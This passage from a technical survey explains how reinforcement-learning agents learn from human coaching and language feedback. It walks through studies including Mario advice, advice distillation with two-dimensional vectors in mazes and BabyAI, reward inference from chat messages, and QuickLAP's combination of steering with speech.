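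Krening points out that, without understanding this flaw, researchers might have discarded the longer setting. Human coaches in the second study liked it best. A more elaborate script might avoid the wall problem, but *Newtonian Action Advice* gives three reasons for doubting that it would replace people:

- Coaches differ, so researchers would need several scripts that contradict one another.
- A script can supply kinds of advice that a person may be unable or unwilling to give.
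- A script is unlikely to reproduce a person's reactions, such as frustration.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, also criticize models that treat people as noisy but rational and their feedback as unbiased. They propose developing more realistic models. Until such models exist, a poor result may come from flaws in the simulated coach, so researchers should check the result with people before rejecting a design.

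### Advice about objects

A coach who gives directions has to watch the agent and speak at the right moment. Krening, Harrison and colleagues had earlier tried to make more use of a single explanation given before training (*Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, 2017). They asked five people to play a version of Mario Bros. and then explain the game to someone who knew nothing about it. The players talked about objects, as in "jump on an enemy", and none mentioned a distance, speed or any other number.

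The researchers therefore attached each piece of advice to a type of object. If the advice for enemies is to jump right, the agent follows it a set number of times (25 in their example) for each position an enemy can have relative to Mario. After that, it relies on its own experience. One agent learned that jumping right worked when an enemy was a moderate distance to the right but injured Mario when the enemy was directly overhead.

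Until the trial period ends, each piece of advice adds 2,000 to an action's value and each warning subtracts 2,000. Suppose a coin and an enemy are both on the screen:

| | Jump right | Walk right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | +2,000 | −2,000 |
| Enemy | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |
| Total | +2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

Without the warnings, jumping right and walking right would tie, much as the soccer rules sometimes cancelled each other out. The warning about walking into enemies breaks the tie. Krening and colleagues show only one comparison, for coins, in which the agent earned about twice as much reward with warnings as with advice alone.

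To tell advice from warnings, the researchers used the sentiment software trained on film reviews. It treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings. This worked badly at first because games are full of unpleasant things. The software marked "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, and only 47% of the sentences it marked as negative in the free explanations were really warnings. The researchers then had it split each negative sentence into clauses and treat the sentence as advice if at least half of them were positive or neutral. Accuracy rose from 56% to 83%. (A later system used sentiment to infer rewards from conversation.)

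The agents learned from a form on which the same five people chose an action for each pictured object. As in the soccer project, the learner never received the sentences people spoke. With the best advice, Mario fell into about 16% of chasms after 400 rounds of training, compared with 34% without advice. Deliberately bad advice did little lasting harm, since the agent soon found something better. Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from because it still earned some reward.

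How the researchers asked also affected what people said. Chasms were the main cause of Mario's deaths, but nobody gave advice about them in the free explanations. When the researchers asked for one action per object, three people mentioned chasms, but nearly every answer was "jump", which is poor advice because jumping on the spot eventually loses the level. Krening and colleagues blame the effort of remembering the objects and fitting an answer into a set format. The pictures and lists on the written form made the task easier, and the answers became more varied again.

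### Models that generate advice for new situations

Other researchers tried to reuse people's descriptions in situations the speakers had never seen. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, trained a neural network to translate a sentence such as "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me" into the state and action it describes. When the agent meets a new state in the game Frogger, it searches the training sentences for the one that best fits that state and some action. The network then uses that sentence to give each action a probability, Pr_lc(a). As in policy shaping, the agent multiplies this by the probability from its own experience, Pr_q(a):

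Pr(a) ∝ Pr_q(a) × Pr_lc(a)

The agent relies heavily on the sentences at first and less as training goes on. On three new maps, agents with this help learned faster than ordinary Q-learning agents. They also beat agents that had received the same recorded moves without the sentences, so the sentences themselves helped. Other trained agents, not people, supplied the moves, and a grammar based on things people had said produced the descriptions, with deliberate errors in 20% or 40% of cases. When moves always worked as intended, agents trained on the descriptions with more errors did better on two maps. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the errors stopped the network from fitting its training data too closely.

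Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the artificial sentences with 1,935 examples of moves that online workers had explained in their own words. One network, adapted from image captioning, looks at the Frogger screen and writes advice for it, such as "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel". Another turns the screen and the advice into a score for each action, A_adv. The agent combines these with scores from its own experience, A_exp, and converts the result into probabilities:

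softmax(α × A_adv + (1 − α) × A_exp)

The weight α starts high and reaches zero after about 6,000 episodes. Tasrin and colleagues then let the agent play another 4,500 episodes without advice. In a version of the game that rewarded only reaching the goal and penalized dying, an agent that never had advice learned to stay put. The advised agent learned to reach the goal and continued to do so after the advice stopped. However, the advised agent received both the workers' moves and their explanations, while the comparison agent received neither. No agent learned from the moves alone, so some of the benefit may have come from the moves rather than the explanations.

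## Maze and robot agents coached with two-dimensional vectors, 2021

Watkins and colleagues presented a method for training agents with a coach at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. The coach guides an agent through a new task. The method then uses recordings of the guided attempts to train a second policy to do the task without advice, as the Frogger agent could after learning from online workers' explanations. They call this advice distillation. In the mazes, where they got their best-known results, the coach sends the agent little more than a pair of numbers at a time, such as (0.17, −0.23).

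### Adding a coach to the decision process

Watkins and colleagues start from a Markov decision process that covers many tasks, ⟨S, A, T, R, ρ, γ, p(τ)⟩. The new symbols are ρ, the probability of starting in each state, and p(τ), the probability of facing each task τ. They then add a set of coaching functions, C = {C¹, C², …}, one for each form of advice, to form a coaching-augmented Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent observes the state and a piece of advice, c, which may be new or left over from a few steps earlier.

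The advice should be local, and the agent should in principle be able to work it out from what it observes, because the coach eventually leaves. If only the coach knew which of two identical doors hid the key, the agent could follow the advice perfectly and still have no way to choose the right door on its own.

### Learning to follow an arrow

Training begins with a grounding phase, in which the agent learns what the advice means. It practises on simple tasks by reinforcement learning, and its policy q takes the advice as an input. The aim is to find the network weights φ that give the highest average total reward:

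max over φ of E [ Σ r(s, a, c) ], with actions chosen by q_φ(a | s, τ, c)

The reward here depends on c, so the agent is rewarded for following the coach as well as for finishing the task. For a simulated four-legged robot, the reward at each step compares the advised direction with the direction the robot's body moved, both scaled to length one. If the advice is (0, 1), the reward is 1 for moving straight up, 0.71 for moving diagonally up and to the right, 0 for moving sideways and −1 for moving down. The robot gets useful feedback from its first step, long before it could reach the end of a maze by chance.

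More abstract advice is harder to ground in this way. When the four-legged robot received only the position of the next waypoint, reinforcement learning barely improved it. Watkins and colleagues therefore use advice the agent already understands to teach it advice it doesn't, which they call bootstrapping. The coach gives both forms during the same attempt. The agent follows the simple one, and the recording stores its actions beside the abstract one. A new policy then learns to produce the same actions from the abstract advice alone:

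max over φ₂ of E [ log q_φ₂(a | s, τ, c_abstract) ]

This is behavioural cloning. The logarithm is highest when the policy is certain to take the recorded action. It is −1.39 when the policy gives that action a probability of 0.25, and −0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

In the maze with the blue key, the coach could send the arrow (0, 1) with the words "go to the blue key". One recording would pair the words with moving up, but after many recordings with the key in different places, the policy could connect the words to the key. Someone still has to supply both forms of advice, but the agent no longer has to learn what a sentence means by trial and error.

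### Training a policy that needs no coach

In the improvement phase, the agent faces a task it has not practised. The coach guides the advice-following policy through it, and a separate policy, π, learns to copy the recorded actions without seeing the advice:

max over θ of E [ log π_θ(a | s, τ) ]

Giving an agent a few waypoints can be much less work than steering it through a whole maze. Waypoints also transfer well to new tasks, since "two squares up" means the same in a maze the agent has never seen.

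In this version, the coach must be present while the agent moves. Watkins and colleagues also let the coach comment on recordings afterwards, as in the earlier example of the agent that walked into the doorway. The policy π attempts the task alone, badly at first, and the coach adds advice at several points in the recording. The advice-following policy q then produces corrected actions, a*, and π trains on them by maximising log π(a* | s, τ), then tries again.

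The coach corrects the mistakes π actually makes and never has to name individual actions, because q chooses them. Advice given afterwards worked at least as well as live advice in the two kinds of maze, but worse in the third test world, a grid with objects and doors. A cruder alternative, in which the coach relabels a failed attempt with the goal it reached instead, did poorly on all but the simplest tasks, though Watkins and colleagues tried only a basic version.

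### Three test worlds

The grid is modified from one that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built in *BabyAI* for research on teaching agents with a person in the loop. The original included a simulated teacher because learning from a person would have taken far too many interactions.

| World | Task | Forms of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze | Move a point to a target | Direction vector; compass direction; waypoint, such as (3, 4); offset waypoint, which is the waypoint minus the agent's own position |
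| Ant maze | Walk a four-legged robot to a target | The same four |
| BabyAI | Find and move objects, open doors | Next action; offset waypoint, with a yes or no for whether to interact with an object; subgoal in words, such as "Open the blue door" |

The agent receives direction vectors and single actions at every step, and more abstract forms of advice less often. In BabyAI, for instance, an offset waypoint gives the place the agent should reach between 2 and 20 steps later. Scripted coaches supplied the advice in the main experiments. The maze coach computed the shortest route to the target and accounted for the agent's current speed.

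The BabyAI test tasks went beyond the practice tasks. Some had locked doors, two had 60 distracting objects instead of 18, and one had yellow targets, which the agent had never had to find in practice.

### What an advice unit measures

Researchers usually report how many steps an agent needs to learn a task. To measure the work a person has to do, Watkins and colleagues counted "advice units", with each piece of advice, reward or demonstrated action counting as one unit.

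By this measure, learning the point mazes with offset waypoints took about 8 times less supervision than learning from demonstrations, and over 20 times less than reinforcement learning with dense rewards, which score every step. These totals include the advice used for grounding. Four new mazes saved enough supervision to make up for that advice, but the ant would have needed many more tasks than the three in the experiment to do the same.

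Watkins and colleagues also report how often the final policy, working without advice, reached the target after a fixed amount of training:

| Point maze | Direction | Compass | Waypoint | Offset waypoint | Demonstrations | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 87% | 27% |
| 7 × 10 | 75% | 77% | 74% | 90% | 73% | 9% |
| 10 × 10 | 69% | 67% | 62% | 85% | 64% | 11% |
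| 13 × 13 | 16% | 35% | 22% | 45% | 28% | 8% |

Each figure averages three runs, and a later version of the paper acknowledges a plotting error in an earlier version, so small differences deserve little weight. The offset waypoint performs best or ties for best at every maze size, but it still fails more than half the time in the largest maze. The ant reached the target in about 80% of attempts in a 3 × 3 maze with the best form of advice, but never reached it in a 7 × 10 maze with any form.

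The reward-only ant also scored zero in the 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 mazes at that point. But when Watkins and colleagues trained it to a million advice units, it became nearly perfect, while the coached agents had stopped improving. A policy that copies coached attempts also copies their faults, and if the agent misreads its advice, more copying won't correct the error. Coaching is therefore most attractive when supervision is hard to get and a moderately good agent is acceptable.

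The advice unit is a rough measure of human effort. The 20-fold reduction applies only if someone would otherwise score every step by hand, but a programmer often writes a reward function once and leaves the agent to train overnight. A sentence also counts the same as a click, though it takes longer to give. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they have no clear way to compare their method with automated rewards.

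The scripted coaches were also unusually reliable. When the researchers replaced a large share of the waypoints with points from neighbouring squares, performance fell considerably. They suspect this test overstates the harm from wrong advice, because a real teacher would notice that the agent was stuck and correct the mistake. Krening's scripted coach likewise did not correct its agent when the agent pushed against a wall.

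### Thirty minutes of clicking

Watkins and colleagues ran a small trial to find out whether the savings would hold with human coaches, all of them researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The coaches practised until they felt comfortable with the controls, then coached for 30 minutes by clicking on the screen. Scripted coaches had already taught the agents to follow waypoints, so the human coaches only had to guide them through new tasks.

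Three people per condition coached agents in BabyAI, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a locked door. Agents that learned from clicked waypoints did slightly worse on average, and had more varied results, than agents that learned from arrow-key demonstrations. Several coaches complained about the clicking and scrolling, whereas the arrow keys were familiar.

Two people coached the ant in each condition. Nobody could demonstrate the task, so the coached ant was compared with one that learned from scripted rewards. Half an hour of human coaching produced a similar result to reinforcement learning with about 3,000 more advice units. Watkins and colleagues call these trials "suggestive not conclusive". The trials are even weaker evidence about non-experts, because no non-experts took part and nobody spoke or typed a sentence.

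### Was the advice rich?

Watkins and colleagues present their method as a way to learn from rich feedback. A group publishing online as the Safe RL Team re-ran and extended the code, and called the advice "not rich at all, coming mostly in the shape of 2-D vector".

"Two-dimensional vectors" is a fair description of the coaching in the mazes, where three of the four forms of advice were pairs of numbers and the other was a choice of four compass directions. It is less fair to BabyAI, where the coach could send subgoals in words. These subgoals were still narrow. A script wrote them, and some included coordinates, as in "Pick up the green key at [6, 3]", which would let an agent find the key without understanding "green" or "key".

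Coaching in words did not produce better agents either. Over the seven BabyAI test tasks, the final policy succeeded 33% of the time on average after coaching with subgoals and 36% after coaching with offset waypoints. Single actions and demonstrations each gave 26%, and reward alone gave 6%. About half the BabyAI policies that followed abstract advice had done badly on the new tasks until the researchers trained them further with simpler advice. One cause was that an agent could confuse the instruction to open a door with the presence of a door in front of it.

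### Sixty-four bits

It is tempting to say that a sentence is richer because it contains more information. BabyAI shows why counting bits doesn't settle the matter. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues defined a small, artificial part of English for the original grid, and its grammar is simple enough to count by hand:

- A description such as "the red ball on your left" has 2 choices of article, 7 of colour (counting none) and 5 of location (counting none). That makes 70 descriptions for each of the four types of object, or 280 in all.
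- There are 280 "go to" commands, 210 "pick up" commands and 70 "open" commands. "Put one thing next to another" allows 210 × 280 = 58,800 more, for a total of 59,360.
- A coach can use one command or join two with "and", which gives about 3.5 billion combinations.
- Linking two of these with "then" or "after you" gives roughly 2 × (3.5 billion)², or 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions.

Picking one of these instructions at random takes about 64 bits, the same as storing two 32-bit numbers. By that count, a two-dimensional vector can represent about as many different instructions as the whole language.

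Most of the vector's bits, however, make little difference to the agent's behavior. It moves in almost exactly the same way for (0.71, 0.71) and (0.7100001, 0.71). None of the language's 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions contains "if", "not" or "because", so a coach could not tell the agent to stay away from the door. A larger set of possible messages may not let a coach express anything more, because that depends on what the numbers or words refer to.

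### What two numbers leave out

Conditions and prohibitions are the clearest examples of what language can express and a two-dimensional vector cannot. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, collected sentences such as "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". No single vector is equivalent to this sentence, because the right direction changes once the agent has been in the water. Until then, the sentence rules out some routes without choosing among the rest. Other sentences in the collection limit how often the agent may step on lava or how close it may come to water.

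Online workers wrote 984 of these sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Like the soccer annotators, they were wording rules they had been given, since the researchers told them what to forbid. The agent learned to translate each sentence into a map of its surroundings, with a 1 for each square that held something forbidden and a 0 elsewhere, and a number for how many visits the rule allowed. For rules about order, it updated the map using a memory of earlier steps. On new sentences and with different rewards, the agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison agents and broke the rules up to 1.8 times less often. Yang and colleagues say the tasks are far from solved.

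In the grid world, the agent's network still received numbers, 49 for the squares in view and one for the limit. Together with the memory, these were enough to represent a prohibition. The problem with the maze vectors is therefore that both numbers describe a place or direction, not that they are numbers.

It is also hard to refer to an object with a two-dimensional vector. The offset (2, 2) leads to the blue key's current square, but if somebody moves the key, that square will be empty, while "go to the blue key" will still be good advice. A vector also can't express a reason. A coach who says "avoid the door because it locks behind you" also implies that the door is safe once something props it open. Finally, a direction applies only where the agent stands, so it can't convey "next time, start with the corridor on the left".

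The coaching also lacked comments on past moves, which seem to be useful. In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recorded attempts in four simulated worlds, including a household grid and a robot arm. Agents trained without language succeeded 38% of the time on average. Adding a comment on the last move ("You have gone to the wrong direction") and a suggestion for the next one raised this to 48%, even with a single fixed wording for each message. When GPT-4 rephrased the messages in many ways, success rose to 58%, although the rewording added no information about the task. As in the main maze experiments, the feedback came from a program that knew the right moves.

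### Why vectors are easy to use

Two-dimensional vectors need no vocabulary, but how easily an agent grounds them also depends on which numbers they contain. Watkins and colleagues found that agents learned to follow an offset waypoint far more easily than a waypoint. The two contain the same information, because an agent that knows its own position can subtract it from the waypoint to get the offset.

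If the waypoint is (3, 4), an agent at (1, 4) should go right, an agent at (5, 4) should go left, and an agent at (3, 1) should go up. A network given the waypoint's coordinates has to learn to combine them with the agent's position. The offsets from the three agents to the waypoint are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 3), and each already points the right way. The coach can click on a map in either case, since the software can calculate the offset.

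Simple directions are still useful for modern robots that accept instructions in words. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) used a vision-language-action model (VLA) that generates each short movement as a series of codes, from its broad shape to its fine detail. When a person presses one of six keys (left, right, forward, back, up or down), the system converts the direction into the same kind of code and replaces the first few codes with the result. The VLA then completes the movement.

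Seven people used the keys to help a robot arm with two household tasks. Success at closing a drawer after putting a toy banana inside rose from 10.0% to 72.5%, and success at swapping objects rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. In another test, the robot always picked up the wrong block when the instruction asked for the green cube. Steering it towards the right one raised success from 0% to 100%, and less than a quarter of the codes came from the steering. The robot had failed to act on a correct instruction, so more words might not have helped. It did not learn from the steering and would need the same help next time.

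More detailed wording often has little effect on current robots. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robot policies would grasp objects in a sensible place. Changing "pick up the pan" to "pick up the pan by the handle" made no significant difference to their success, and no policy succeeded more than 30% of the time. The longer instruction tells a person more, but it doesn't help a policy that hasn't learned to connect "by the handle" with a way of grasping.

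*MolmoAct* (2025) lets a user draw a path of up to five points on the robot's camera image, partly because teaching a robot to follow words reliably takes a large and varied set of instructions paired with actions. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), Chen, Bhatia and colleagues trained a robot on nearly two million commands, ranging from whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot") to single motions, image coordinates and mixtures of these. Coordinates help when the robot doesn't know an object's name, or when several similar objects are on the table. Chen and colleagues found that different tasks suit different kinds of command, which is a good reason to let a coach use both words and coordinates.

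### A layer that turns sentences into vectors

To move from simple to abstract advice, the Safe RL Team kept the policy that could already follow directions and put a small neural network in front of it to convert offset waypoints into directions. The network had to take the agent's situation into account, because waypoints sent only occasionally soon go out of date. If the coach sends (3, 0) and the agent moves two squares right, the waypoint is only one square away, but the latest advice is still (3, 0).

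After about seven hours of training, the converter's mean squared error was about 2.5, a typical error of around 1.6 in each component, for directions whose components ranged from −3.8 to 3.8. If the true values were spread evenly over that range, always outputting (0, 0) would give a mean squared error of 4.8, only about twice as high. An earlier version reached 0.5 in an hour, but it worked only if the coach kept sending new waypoints. The training examples also had no walls inside the maze.

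The group then compared the two methods in the point maze. With direction advice, the agent's average reward had reached 0.080. After the switch to waypoints, it fell to 0.005 with the original method and 0.010 with the converter. After 400 more rounds of training, it was 0.007 with the original method and 0.038 with the converter. The original method trains a new policy at this stage, so a slow start is expected, and a fault ended its run soon afterwards. The Safe RL Team suspects that the original method would eventually do better, because the converter's directions would always be slightly wrong.

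The group proposed but did not build a language-processing layer that would turn a coach's sentences into an advice signal. With it, coaches "would not need to have a technical background" and would no longer have to send cryptic numbers.

Such a layer would be another converter, taking a sentence instead of a waypoint. It could easily handle "go up and to the right". For "stay away from the door", it would have to plan the safe route itself and give the agent only arrows. A distilled policy might still learn to avoid doors if enough of the coached attempts kept clear of them, but it would need many recordings to learn what the coach had said in one sentence. The bootstrapping method could preserve the sentence by recording it beside the arrows and training a policy to act on the words directly. Researchers have since distilled robot policies from coaches who use language.

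## Free conversation turned into a reward function, 2020

The coaches in the mazes could only give advice in forms the researchers had chosen. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let coaches type whatever they liked. Their program takes messages such as "Good job" and "I think Yellow is bad" and estimates what the coach values. It represents this estimate as a reward function made of weights on features, as in the first maze example, and the agent uses the weights to choose its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards behind a person's behaviour, and this method applies the same idea to a person's words.

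### A game in which only the teacher sees the values

Sumers and colleagues first wanted to know how people teach when they can choose the form their teaching takes. They recruited 104 pairs of online workers. In each pair, the learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes while the teacher watched. Each level had 20 shapes, five in each corner of the screen. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. The learner had eight seconds, enough time to reach one corner. The teacher could then send as many chat messages as they wanted before the next level. Each pair played ten levels.

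An object's colour showed whether it was good or bad, and its shape showed how good or bad it was. For one teacher, pink squares were worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3, while for another the colours and shapes were reversed. The three colours can be assigned in six ways and so can the three shapes, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible sets of values. The objects changed on every level but the teacher's values did not, so a learner who worked them out could use them for the rest of the game.

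### What the teachers typed

The messages fell into three kinds:

| Kind of feedback | What it is about | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | What the learner just did | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% |
| Descriptive | Which features are good or bad | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% |
| Imperative | What the learner should have done | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

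Some episodes contained more than one kind. The shares are approximate, because a trained classifier sorted the messages and it made some mistakes.

An agent that understood only commands would have had nothing to learn from after about 94% of the levels. Sumers and colleagues say commands were rare because the best selection of objects was hard to put into words. A command also came too late to help, because the level it referred to was already over.

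Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as their learners improved. On the sixth level, where learners scored badly, the trend reversed. Education researchers call this graduated help "scaffolding". Scaffolding is a problem for any system that accepts only one kind of feedback, because the same teacher will want to give different kinds at different times. But some learners ignored their teachers, and some teachers misunderstood the game or sent irrelevant messages. Sumers and colleagues kept these conversations in the data.

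### A score and a target

The program splits each message at its punctuation and extracts two things from every piece. One is a sentiment score, ζ, from an existing tool designed for social media posts. The tool's output runs from −1 to 1, and the program multiplies it by 30. The other is a target, f, which lists the features the sentiment is about. The target depends on the kind of feedback:

- For evaluative feedback, it is the objects the learner has just collected.
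- For imperative feedback, it is the objects in the corner that the message mentions.
- For descriptive feedback, it is the features that the message names.

When a teacher says "good job" to a learner that has just collected three pink squares, the praise is evidence that the teacher likes pink squares, even though it doesn't mention them. The policy-shaping agent in Krening's study could apply sentiment only to its own actions, so it would have taken "yellow is bad" as criticism of whatever it had just done.

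The program finds the targets with a small classifier and hand-written lists of synonyms ("pink", "magenta", "purple", "violet"). This worked because the researchers had picked colours and shapes that are easy to name, but a new game would need new lists.

### One message, one update

The program assumes that the sentiment score equals the combined value of the target features plus some random noise:

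ζ ~ Normal(f · w, σ²)

Here w is the list of weights the program is trying to estimate, f · w adds up the weights of the target features, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Before the first message, each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts it between −10 and 10 with a probability of about 95%. Each message then shifts the estimates by Bayesian linear regression. For a message about a single feature, the arithmetic is short:

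K = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

new mean = old mean + K × (ζ − old mean)

new variance = (1 − K) × prior variance

Suppose the noise variance is also 25, and treat "yellow" as one feature. The sentiment tool scores "yellow is bad" at −16. K is 25 / 50 = 0.5, so the estimated value of yellow falls from 0 to −8 and its variance halves to 12.5. The program now treats yellow as bad, but further feedback could still change its estimate.

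On the next level, the learner collects one pink object and one yellow one, and the teacher types some praise that scores +17. The program treats the praise as applying equally to both colors, and its current estimates predict a score of −4. Because the actual score is 21 points higher, the regression raises pink from 0 to about 7.6 and yellow from −8 to about −4.2. Pink moves twice as far because its estimate was less certain. The teacher may have been pleased only about the pink object, but the program can't tell this from the praise, so the update partly undoes the effect of a correct description.

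Sumers and colleagues actually used a noise variance of 0.5, which they chose by trying a range of values. With that variance, the first message alone would lower the estimate for yellow to −15.7. The program therefore takes each message almost at face value, although the −16 measures how negative the wording is, not how many points a yellow object takes away.

### Three learners and 148 new teachers

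The program described so far, the "literal" learner, doesn't account for what people leave out. A teacher who types "pink circles" almost certainly means that pink circles are good, but the words have no sentiment, so the literal learner scores the message as zero. The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles that speakers are brief and relevant. It treats a neutral message as mildly positive (+15). It also assumes that features the teacher didn't mention are not worth collecting, and lowers their weights after each message.

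The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the weights directly from the words and the objects collected. Sumers and colleagues did not build the three kinds of feedback into it. They trained it on 388 episodes from the human pairs, which they expanded 36-fold by swapping the colours and shapes in both the levels and the messages.

They then recruited 148 new people and had each one teach one of the three learners. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels:

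| Learner | With live teachers | Replaying the earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. It nearly matched the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each level. The programs also improved faster over the ten levels with live teachers than with replayed conversations, probably because a live teacher can respond to the learner's mistakes.

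This is much stronger evidence about untrained coaches than the soccer or maze experiments gave, because online workers typed in their own words and the agent learned from those words during the game. The game is very simple, though, with nine combinations of colour and shape and no planning beyond choosing what to collect.

Sumers and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback separately, using messages from many teachers and 100 new levels. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 from descriptions, 50.4 from evaluations and 31.7 from commands. Its assumptions about conversation helped most with descriptions, from which the literal learner scored 40.6. The neural network scored 53.2 from descriptions but mishandled negative ones such as "yellow is bad", which were rare in its training data.

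### Fewer bits, longer use

The game also shows that a shorter message can be more useful. A learner who reaches a corner can collect one or more of its five objects, which gives 31 possible selections, or 124 over the four corners. Telling the learner exactly which selection to make therefore takes log₂ 124, or about 7 bits, and the advice is useless on the next level because the objects are different. Naming one of the 36 reward functions takes log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, and the learner can use it on every level. Over ten levels, a teacher who dictated each selection would need about 70 bits instead of 5.2.

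Knowing even part of the reward function helps a lot. If only one colour is bad, "yellow is bad" cuts the 36 possibilities to 12. That is about 1.6 bits of information, less than the 2 bits in "top left", but it remains true after the level ends. "Top left" applies only temporarily, as the maze vectors did.

In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) found a similar advantage in a flight-booking task. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight, but it also suggests that the customer prefers JetBlue in general. Their model infers such preferences directly from the wording. It predicted the best choices in new situations more accurately than an earlier approach that first translates the sentence into an action and then infers rewards from that action.

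A reward function is useful only if the agent can work out how to earn the reward. Collecting pink squares is easy once you know they are valuable, but the four-legged robot in the mazes would have gained little from a description of its goal, because it couldn't yet find its way there.

### When an instruction is better

How long the advice has to last also matters. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this with a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. A green mushroom is worth 2 points and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, while red and solid mushrooms get nothing for those features. Each patch contains three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. The guide sees only the first patch, but the tourist may go on to others with nothing except the guide's one piece of advice. If the tourist visits H patches in all,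 the value of the advice is:

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unknown patch

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). In the paper's model, a tourist who receives an instruction obeys it if that mushroom is there and otherwise picks at random. A tourist who receives a description strongly favours mushrooms with the good feature. These rules give the following values:

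| Advice | This patch | Unknown patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | **0.79** |

The instruction is best if the tourist visits only the current patch. If the tourist visits two patches, the description of spots does slightly better because it is useful in both. If the tourist visits four, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight.

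Ninety-nine people then each played the guide for 28 tourists. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest, as the analysis predicts. They chose their advice from menus, so the experiment tested what people choose to communicate but not how they would word it. Instructions made up 43% of the advice, far more than in the earlier game, where commands came after the level had finished.

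An instruction can also be evidence about rewards. If the guide says to take the spotted red mushroom, spots are probably good. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that makes this inference and also estimates how many patches the guide had in mind. It averaged 0.94 points in unknown patches, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took the advice literally. A tourist who knew all the values would average 1.75. The whole gain came from instructions, and the new listener did slightly worse than the literal one on descriptions. People nearly always described the mushrooms truthfully, but the model predicted that they would exaggerate for effect.

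Taking instructions literally has another drawback. More than half of the instructions named a mushroom that was not the best kind overall. A learner that follows them literally keeps picking that kind even after its own experience has shown that another is better.

### Words combined with steering

Words are often better at conveying which things matter than how much they matter. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets some of the missing information from the person's actions. In its main study, someone in a driving simulator corrects a self-driving car by turning the wheel while saying something like "Stay away from the cones".

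Steering alone is ambiguous. A driver who swerves away from a cone may bring the car closer to a puddle, and a system that learns only from the wheel will conclude that the driver likes puddles. QuickLAP therefore passes the sentence to a language model twice. The first pass marks which features the sentence is about. The second proposes a change, μ, to the weight of each feature, with a level of confidence. The system then updates each weight θ:

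new θ = θ + [σ² / (Λσ² + 1)] × ΔΦ + [1 / (Λσ² + 1)] × μ

ΔΦ is the change the steering caused in the feature. σ² is the uncertainty about the language model's proposal, so it is small when the model is confident. Λ controls how close the new weight stays to the old one. It is low for features the sentence is about and high for the others.

Suppose a driver steers 2 units further from a cone and 1 unit closer to a puddle, and the language model proposes raising the weight on distance from cones by 5. With Λ = 1 and a confident proposal (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 0.09 × 2 + 0.91 × 5, or about 4.7. If the driver had said only "Be careful" and the same proposal had σ² = 10, the weight would rise by about 2.3, mostly because of the steering. The driver doesn't mention puddles, so Λ for that feature might be 100, and its weight would fall by no more than 0.01. A system that learned only from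 the steering, with Λ = 1, would have lowered it by 1.

In simulated driving, the steering seemed to make little difference. A version that updated the weights only from the language model's proposals was about as accurate as the full system, although the language model still received a description of the steering. The simulated drivers' sentences, such as "Steer clear of the cone", closely matched the system's features. When 15 non-experts taught the car, however, some gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any one feature. With these drivers, the full system learned significantly more accurate weights than the version without the steering update (p = 0.015) and the version without language (p = 0.040). It also coped with one driver who said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle and another who said "coin" instead of "cone".

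The drivers found QuickLAP easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. They had watched the desired driving beforehand, so the study tested whether people could convey a preference they had been shown, which is easier to score than a preference of their own.

### Features that nobody thought of

QuickLAP had up to six driving features, all defined in advance. If the list leaves out school crossings, no sentence about school crossings can change the right weight. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system, FLEX, that lets the coach's words change the list itself. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can make three edits:

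1. Add a missing feature, such as the distance between the cup and the laptop.
2. Broaden a feature that is too specific, so that it covers all electronics.
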